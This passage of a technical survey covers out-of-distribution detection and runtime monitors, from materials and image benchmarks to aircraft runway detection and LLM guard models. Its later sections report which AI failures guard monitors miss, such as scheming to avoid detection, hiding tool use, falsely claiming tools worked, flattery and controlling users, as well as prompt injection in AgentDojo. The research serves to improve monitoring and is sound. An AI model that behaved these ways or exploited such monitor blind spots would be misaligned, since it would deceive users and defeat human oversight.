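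Fifteen detectors that had mostly been validated on images performed close to chance. The best, which uses cosine similarity, had a mean AUROC of 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings. To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on labelled ID and OOD features, as Li and colleagues did with their oracle. They call the failure a method bottleneck if a probe succeeds, because the features then contain a signal that the detectors do not use. They call it an encoder bottleneck if the probe fails too, because the features lack the signal.

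| Predicted property | Probe | Average detector | Cosine detector | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

These AUROCs are averages, and for the first two properties the results vary widely between settings. In some settings the probe's AUROC was close to 1 while the cosine detector's stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. Yu and colleagues compared each probe with probes trained on shuffled labels and found a clear signal in more than a quarter of the settings for the first two properties, but in almost none for the other three. A small neural network used as a probe gave nearly the same results as the linear one.

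A property is labeled a "method bottleneck" only if the probe beats the average detector by at least 0.05. Against the cosine detector, the probe's lead is 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus, so neither property would qualify, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The encoder label does not depend on the choice of detector.

But the result for bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, is surprising. The network computes its prediction from the same features that the probe receives, and carbides tend to be stiff, so a probe should be able to separate many of them from other materials by the predicted bulk modulus alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting this property requires only coarse information, such as density and average bond stiffness, but that information should also differ between some of the groups. An independent replication would be valuable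 before anyone concludes that these networks discard the signal completely.

Detection improved where the shift caused larger errors. In 153 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was higher on OOD materials than on ID ones. Among these, each doubling of the ratio of OOD error to ID error was associated with a rise of about 0.18 in the cosine detector's AUROC. In the other 111 settings, the network predicted OOD materials at least as well as ID ones, so missing them would do little harm on average. The detectors still failed to flag most unreliable predictions. Compared with random rejection, rejecting the inputs they rated most unusual gave between 14% and 37% of the improvement that a perfect ranking of the errors would give.

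### Whether the best detector stays the best

A detector that does best on some dataset pairings may not do best on others, which matters to a designer who cannot test their own pairing. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of this that moved from small images to ImageNet and Places, a large collection of scenes. Training methods that reshape the features gave less benefit on these datasets than on small images. ODIN, which slightly alters the input and applies a temperature to the softmax, was among the better choices.

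Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairings, using the same network architecture and no OOD data for tuning. Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairings and than ODIN on 12. When they trained on a tenth of the ID data, it beat MSP on only 7 pairings and ODIN on only 3. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features, and a tenth of CIFAR-100's training set is 5,000 images. The ranking still reversed when they tuned the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis on OOD examples.

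Two artificial datasets show that such disagreements need not come from poor tuning. In the first, the OOD points lie far from the ID points and from the boundary between the two ID classes. MSP is higher for these OOD points than for any ID point, so its AUROC is 0, while the distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points. MSP has an AUROC of 1, but the distance score has an AUROC of 0.325 because most ID points are farther from their nearest training point than the OOD points are from the strays.

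The results on real images are less evenly balanced between methods than these examples. With full training data, MSP did worse than both other methods on 14 of 16 pairings, so a designer with plenty of data had some reason to prefer either of them. However, *OpenOOD v1.5* notes that the comparison covers only three small ID datasets and three methods.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ran a much broader test with 22 scores and four ID datasets. They grouped OOD datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. They measured how many wrong predictions get through as the system accepts more inputs, so their results do not translate directly into AUROCs. For each setting, they identified the group of scores statistically tied for first place.

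The best-performing score depended on both the network and how far the OOD data was from the ID data. With a convolutional network trained from scratch, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near-OOD data. On far-OOD data, the best scores compared features with class prototypes, decision boundaries or nearby training examples. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, many of the best scores measured the error in reconstructing a new image's features from a low-dimensional summary of the ID features. Normalising the features before computing the Mahalanobis score improved it in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network, but the normalised score still rarely ranked first there. On ImageNet models, it ranked first most often.

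These changes were partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly the training features cluster around their class means and how well those means line up with the classifier's weights. A simple model used these measurements to shortlist scores for an unseen network, without OOD data. When they moved from one convolutional architecture to another, the gap to the best possible score was 55% to 80% smaller for the shortlist than for the best single fixed score.

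That comparison flatters the shortlist, because it contains about 8 of the 22 scores and the evaluation uses whichever of them turns out best on the OOD data. A designer would still have to guess which one that is. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer baseline:

| OOD distance | Best fixed score | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
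| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The numbers are shortfalls, so lower is better. The prediction still helps, but much of its advantage over a fixed score comes from having several attempts. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones.

The ranking of OOD datasets by difficulty may be more consistent than the ranking of detectors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) applied several detectors to models trained on CIFAR-10. Energy, Mahalanobis and a third score all placed CIFAR-10 images that were mirrored or altered by a weak adversarial attack close to the ID data, and butterflies and MNIST digits further away. Switching detectors may therefore not help much with a difficult dataset. The scores of different OOD datasets also overlapped heavily, so a high score was not enough to tell what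 kind of OOD input had produced it.

### Errors in the test data

Some benchmark scores are misleading because the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains in-distribution images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet and found that in some of them, more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image as in-distribution, the benchmark scores it as an error.

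Suppose a share $c$ of the OOD test images are really ID and get the same scores as other ID images. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ then has a measured AUROC of

$$(1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}.$$

If $c$ is one half, a perfect detector scores only 0.75. This effect alone would not change how detectors rank, but the mislabelled images may also differ in style from ImageNet photographs. A detector that reacts to style will flag these images, and the flags will count as correct, so the labelling errors can also rank a worse detector above a better one.

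These errors are hard to remove. *ImageNet-OOD* cites "pastry dough", an OOD class in an earlier test set, although ImageNet has the class "dough". Other classes, such as "basin" and "lakeside", have different names but nearly identical pictures. To build a cleaner test set, the researchers started from ImageNet-21K and removed every ImageNet class along with its broader and narrower categories. They then spent 20 hours selecting 637 classes by hand and 6 more checking the 31,807 images.

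They also removed all living things, because categories such as "herbivore" overlap with the species in ImageNet. A score on ImageNet-OOD therefore doesn't show how well a detector handles unfamiliar animals or plants. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image in their own test set, NINCO, for ID objects. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). But *ImageNet-OOD* warns that small test sets from other sources, including NINCO, may differ from ImageNet in style, which a detector can exploit.

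Balachandran found a different error, in the data used to fit a detector. The test treated memos as the OOD class in a collection of scanned documents. A detector that measures how a network reacts when some of its parts are switched off had an AUROC of only 0.326, although a linear classifier with access to the labels separated memos perfectly. The network had trained on memos and the detector's ID data included them, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar, even more familiar than the held-out ID documents.

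Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and retrained the network. The AUROC rose to 0.911. The Mahalanobis score also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937, so the problem was not specific to one detector. Balachandran retrained 35 models in all, including 15 for text.

Near-perfect separation with labels but poor detection without them can be a warning sign of a leak. Balachandran's test raises an alarm if a linear classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of Mahalanobis and kNN stays below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 leaks Balachandran deliberately created and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. These 52 settings share four networks, so they are far from independent.

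The test raised one alarm across 24 standard image benchmarks, on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. Balachandran attributes the alarm to the difficulty of the pairing, since there was no leak. The benchmarks cover 12 dataset pairings with two networks each, and none uses ImageNet as the ID dataset. The paper is a single-author preprint, and poor results in Balachandran's earlier audit revealed the leak that prompted it. The paper is good evidence that such a leak can reverse a result, but it does not show that such leaks are common in published benchmarks.

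Balachandran's audit also counts STL-10 as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, which is questionable because the two share nine of their ten classes. If the aim is to find new classes, most STL-10 images are ID, so a higher AUROC on this pairing would mean more false alarms.

The test checks for scores that are too low, so it cannot detect scores that pretraining has made too high. For example, removing memos from the fine-tuning data does not remove similar documents from the pretraining data.

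### From a tested pairing to a third dataset

Suppose a detector does well on a pairing with OOD distribution $Q$, and the designer wants to know how it will do on a third dataset from a distribution $R$. If no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common under $R$ as under $Q$, then

$$\text{miss rate on } R \;\le\; c \cdot \text{miss rate on } Q.$$

A detector that misses 2% of a set of house numbers will miss at most 6% of a second set that contains the same kinds of pictures in other proportions, provided no kind is more than three times as common as in the first. If the second set includes pictures that never occur in the first, this method gives no bound on its miss rate. A detector's score on house numbers, however high, therefore gives no bound on its miss rate for textures.

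Testing on several OOD datasets helps in a similarly limited way. If the third dataset is a mixture of tested ones, its AUROC is the weighted average of theirs. For example, an equal mixture of datasets with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.60 gives 0.795. Datasets that are not such mixtures can still have any AUROC. Resemblance to a tested dataset is not a reliable guide either. In the photographs of metal nuts, changing only the colour group of the ink lowered the kNN detector's AUROC from 0.710 to 0.369.

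The false-alarm rate stays the same for any third dataset, as long as the ID data, the model and the threshold don't change. A good score also shows that the model's features differ in some way between the two tested datasets, but the features may not capture the difference that matters for the third, and a different detector might work better on it.

If the designer can collect examples of the third dataset, a few hundred are enough to test the detector on it directly. A detector that catches all 299 independent examples has a miss rate below 1% on that distribution with 95% confidence, because a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all.

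## What the limits mean for the design of monitors

Benchmarks measure whether a detector recognises data from another source, but people who deploy a detector usually want to stop wrong predictions before they do harm. Guérin and colleagues would therefore judge a runtime monitor by the errors it catches.

### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Let $f$ be the model and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. The scope of the model is the set of inputs it gets right:

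$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

Guérin and colleagues use the term out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection for the task of rejecting inputs that a model gets wrong. The scope depends on the model, so a second network trained on the same data needs a different monitor. A perfect OOD detector can still fail at OMS detection, because it rejects OOD inputs that the model handles correctly and accepts ID inputs that the model gets wrong.

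Researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true ID and OOD labels, then measured how many of a network's errors it caught. They used two networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and paired each of these ID datasets with nine OOD datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. On the new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught fewer on the altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

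These shares depend on how many test inputs are OOD. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on ID images and always wrong on new classes. If half the inputs show new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches $1/1.06 \approx 94\%$ of all errors. If one input in a thousand does, it catches

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999\times 0.06} \approx 1.6\%.$$

So the case for OMS detection is stronger in most deployments than in the experiment.

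Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors under both targets, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the most errors of the six. This was not apparent from the OOD results. Removing misclassified training images before drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

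They add that OMS performance is easy to measure because researchers can check the model's predictions against labelled data, but this holds only for data already collected. Nobody can sample unforeseen inputs in advance, so nobody can sample the model's errors on them either. When an input belongs to a new class, every prediction is wrong, so detecting OOD inputs and detecting model errors become the same task. The impossibility argument for OOD detectors therefore also applies to OMS monitors.

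Changing the target does help with errors on ID inputs. A designer can collect these errors from held-out labelled data and set the threshold so that the monitor accepts at most, say, 10% of them, though it will then also reject some correct predictions. In the example above, ID errors outnumber new-class errors by about 60 to 1. But the designer knew about the 6% error rate before deployment and could plan for it, while test results don't include errors on unforeseen inputs. A monitor should therefore handle both kinds of error, and the designer has to test each separately.

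### What false alarms cost when OOD inputs are rare

When one input in 1,000 is OOD, only about 1.5% of the alarms from the example detector described at the start (AUROC 0.95) are real. Over a million inputs, it catches 750 OOD inputs, misses 250 and raises 49,950 false alarms. A person who spends one minute on each alarm needs 845 hours to find the 750.

A stricter threshold does not solve this. With the same two normal curves, lowering the false-alarm rate to about 7 in 100,000 makes half of the alarms real, but the detector then misses 93% of the OOD inputs. Adding a second detector can work better. Suppose it is slower and more accurate, examines only the flagged inputs, catches 90% of the OOD inputs among them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That leaves 675 real alarms and about 500 false ones. More than half of the alarms are then real, but total misses rise from 250 to 325. These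 figures hold only if the second detector does not make its mistakes on the same inputs as the first, which is doubtful if both use the same features.

If a system discards every flagged prediction, false alarms can make it perform worse than it would without a monitor. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested a small classifier with each of three monitors and scored the whole system by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the system is always right and 0 if it is no better than random. On familiar German traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The network and monitors are old, so current systems may lose less, but any monitor that discards predictions at random from a 96% accurate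 classifier will mostly discard correct ones.

### Safety requirements for a detector

Safety engineers start from a declared operating domain, a description of the conditions in which a system has to work. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, derive requirements for a detector from such a domain. They treat the detector as the checker in a "doer–checker" design, where one component acts and another can veto it. Their four requirements are:

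1. The detector accepts only inputs that lie inside the declared domain.
2. If the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate is below a limit $\epsilon$ fixed in advance.
4. The detector rejects every input about which the classifier is uncertain.

The first and fourth concern the detector, and a designer can check them separately. The third concerns the classifier's predictions on the inputs that the detector accepts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to show that the classifier's error rate on these inputs is below $\epsilon$. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, 2,995 independent accepted inputs without an error would establish this with 95% confidence, provided they come from the same distribution as later inputs.

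A detector that rejects everything satisfies all four requirements, so the designer also needs a limit on false alarms.

The first requirement is the hardest to test because testing it takes inputs from outside the domain. For cars, Cheng and colleagues propose first selling the cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners use in all reasonable conditions. A year of recordings from these cars then includes snow and other conditions that a later self-driving feature would exclude. These recordings replace a convenient benchmark dataset with inputs that really occur, although a year of driving may contain few examples of the rarest ones. The requirement is that the detector never accepts an input from outside the domain, which testing cannot prove because it can only bound how often this happens.

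For the fourth requirement, they advise against relying on the classifier's own confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. A tester can instead make small random changes to an input and check whether the prediction stays the same.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, combined several kinds of monitor in one system, treating OOD and OMS monitoring as complements. The network they monitored has to find the runway in an image taken from an aircraft on approach. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, places it too inaccurately or reports one that isn't there.

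The first monitor checks the operating domain. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors would supply, and rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles out or rolls by more than 10 degrees. The OOD monitor uses only the image, and rejects it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor draws boxes around the network's internal features for correct detections and rejects detections that fall outside them. Dario and colleagues count every method that uses a model's features or outputs as OMS monitoring, so under their definitions most of the classifier-based detectors in earlier sections would be OMS monitors.

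They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column can be calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
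| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors roughly halve the number of errors that get through, and this reduction is nearly the sum of what each monitor achieves alone. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors are complementary. But the three also reject 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would remove errors amounting to 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. As the last column shows, a prediction that passes all three monitors is only slightly more likely to be right than one from the unmonitored network. Only the OMS monitor does clearly better than chance on its own. The operating-domain monitor has a separate justification, since nobody has promised that the system works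 outside its domain, but it is not a good way to find errors on these images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

The second experiment shows why they keep an OOD monitor anyway. They corrupted the test images with noise, blur, fog and brightness at three strengths. With medium Gaussian noise, the network made errors on 60.0% of all images. The OMS monitor caught errors on only 3.7% of all images, while the OOD monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. This supports the reply to Guérin and colleagues' argument, because a monitor built to catch errors failed on errors of a kind missing from its training data. The OOD monitor also missed errors. With medium "frosted" blur, which hardly changes its four measurements, it caught only about 16% of them.

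### Monitoring language models

Developers of language models face the same question. A guard model is a classifier that estimates how likely a conversation between a user and an AI assistant is to be unsafe. It learns from examples of unsafe behaviour, so it may miss kinds that its developers did not foresee. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether adding OOD detectors helps.

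Existing guard models have already trained on most known failures, so it is hard to find test cases that are unfamiliar to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and held back seven kinds of failure for testing. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. The pretraining data of the underlying language models may include descriptions of such failures, so the test sets are unfamiliar only relative to the safety training.

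They added two detectors to the guard. One is a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations, which measures a conversation's perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts its words on average. The other is a Mahalanobis distance on the guard's own internal features. The combined score is

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations that the monitor catches. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires no OOD examples.

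The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for guards built on the open model Gemma 2 9B. The threshold flags 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a failed or missing tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
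| Hiding the use of a tool from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as an improvement in average recall from 39% to 45%, but their average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, on which every version does well. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The detectors therefore help slightly more than the overall figures show, but the monitor still misses about three in five of the failures it was built to find.

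The detectors add over 20 percentage points on jailbreaks but almost nothing on insecure code or deception about tools. In the training data, tool calls always succeed and are labeled "safe", so the guard apparently learned to treat conversations with such calls as safe. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a tool barely changes it, while flattery raises it throughout. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis distance lowered recall on hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%. An ensemble of five guards averaged 37.1%, no better than a single guard, because its members mostly gave the same verdicts.

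Feng and colleagues also report that adding OOD detection to a small guard helped more than using a guard with 20 times as many parameters. In another family of models, Qwen2.5, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 29.3% alone and 36.7% with both detectors, while a guard with 32 billion parameters averaged 36.0% alone. The 0.7-point lead is small, and it doesn't hold in every category. The small guard with detectors was much better on scheming (43.3% against 24.8%), but the large guard was better on attempts to control the user (86.3% against 74.2%). The combination also needs a second model to compute perplexity, so the large guard has closer to 10 times as many parameters.

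The benefit also varied with the model. Adding both detectors raised the average of the 32-billion-parameter guard by 7.5 points, but that of a guard based on Gemma 2 27B by only 0.4. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the Gemma guard poorly. All of these models are small by current standards, and their guards had restricted training, so the recall figures don't apply to the monitors that AI companies use. But they show that a guard can catch 91% of familiar failures and almost none of an unfamiliar kind at the same threshold.

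### Thresholds that limit misses

The threshold in MOOD limits only false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a threshold $\lambda$ that limits misses. After each step of a model's output, the monitor receives a safety score $s_t$, for example from a guard model, and it raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below $\lambda$. The system can then stop the output, pass it to a stronger checker or call in a person.

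To limit false alarms, the designer collects $n$ safe outputs and computes $\hat R(\lambda)$, the share of them in which any step falls below $\lambda$. Conformal risk control, a relative of the conformal p-values discussed earlier, then picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

The false-alarm rate is then at most $\epsilon$ on average over calibration sets. With 199 safe outputs and $\epsilon = 5\%$, the monitor may flag at most nine of them. To limit misses instead, the designer calibrates on unsafe outputs, defines $\hat R(\lambda)$ as the share that never trigger an alarm, and picks the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies the same inequality. With 199 unsafe outputs and the same $\epsilon$, the monitor may miss at most nine.

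This is a real guarantee about misses for any score, but it requires a set of labelled unsafe outputs that are exchangeable with those in deployment. A designer can meet this condition for known failures that keep occurring in the same form, but not for unforeseen ones. In MOOD, for example, the Gemma 2 9B guard missed about 9% of the familiar unsafe conversations at its threshold, so a designer could truthfully certify a miss rate near 10% for those. At the same threshold, the guard missed over 97% of the conversations with hidden tool use.

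With a poor score, the guarantee also requires a threshold so high that many safe outputs trigger an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues used two scores to check mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B, a small language model. At a false-alarm level of about 30%, a separate model trained to judge each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. The probabilities that Mistral-7B assigned to its own words, which require no extra computation, caught only about half.

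*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the idea to agents that carry out tasks by calling tools. If an episode has up to $H$ steps and the monitor misses a violation at any one step with probability at most $\delta/H$, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over the episode. For $\delta = 5\%$ and ten steps, the miss rate at each step can be at most 0.5%. By the inequality above, this requires at least 199 examples of violations. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division by $H$, so 19 episodes can be enough. Either way, the calibration examples must be exchangeable with what the agent does in deployment.

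### Rules for a designer

Since every limit on misses applies to a stated set of inputs, a designer should begin by listing the shifts that the monitor covers, described by features it can observe. Cheng and colleagues consider a car that may drive only in Munich. A detector is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city, so the domain should refer to visible attributes such as the weather or the features of pedestrians, and a position sensor can check the city. The list should also include harmless shifts, so that the designer knows to add examples of them to the detector's training data. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%, although its false-alarm rate on familiar conversations was 1%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's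 training data reduced the 98.4% to 7.6% and left recall on the unsafe test sets unchanged.

Monitors should be tested on kinds of shift that played no part in building them. Feng and colleagues examined whether training on more kinds of failure removes the need for such tests. For each of the seven test sets, they trained one guard on the other six together and compared it with six guards trained on one set each, counting a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. If variety itself helped, the single guard should do better. With Gemma 2 2B, it caught 22.7% of hidden tool use, against 7.5% for the six, but only 8.0% of the deception about failed tools, against 16.7%. The comparison favored the six, since each could raise its own false alarms, but the results still give no reason to expect that a varied training set covers the next kind of failure. The held-out kind should also differ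 clearly from the others. Training on one of the two sets about deceptive tool use improved detection of the other, so a test that held out only one of them would overestimate how well the monitor detects new kinds of failure.

Reports should give the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and state whether that rate counts single inputs or whole tasks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict unsafe behaviour. One experiment used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent encounters malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The agent attempted each task ten times, and the best monitor ranked the attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. But with a threshold meant to give false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such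 tasks and therefore calls the evidence insufficient, but two more would hardly change the result. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with the text caught 64% and 72% at thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, more than monitors that used only the text, so activations can be useful.

The unit matters because false alarms accumulate. If a monitor checks a safe task $n$ times, with independent false alarms at rate $p$, the chance of at least one is

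$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each independent check has a false-alarm probability of $p = 5\%$, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Gao avoids this problem by calibrating on the highest score in each safe task, but this takes many independent tasks. If the threshold is the highest of $m$ such scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping the rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence therefore requires $m$ to be at least 59. One of Gao's settings had only 23 tasks, so the procedure set no threshold. Having enough tasks is still not sufficient if deployment differs from calibration. On AgentDojo, three monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test tasks.

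Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for the inputs that the monitor misses, as well as those it flags. The guards that Feng and colleagues trained on MOOD's restricted set all caught less than 4% of the insecure code, with or without OOD detectors, so whoever runs that code cannot assume it is safe because the monitor gave no warning. The fallback must work even when nothing recognises the input as unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues describe one for vehicles, a rule that uses distance and speed sensors to check whether the vehicle can stop before it reaches an obstacle. The rule works the same way whether or not the image classifier has seen such an obstacle before. For software agents, Gao recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that cannot send data to third parties will not leak a user's records that way, even if every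 monitor accepts the conversation.
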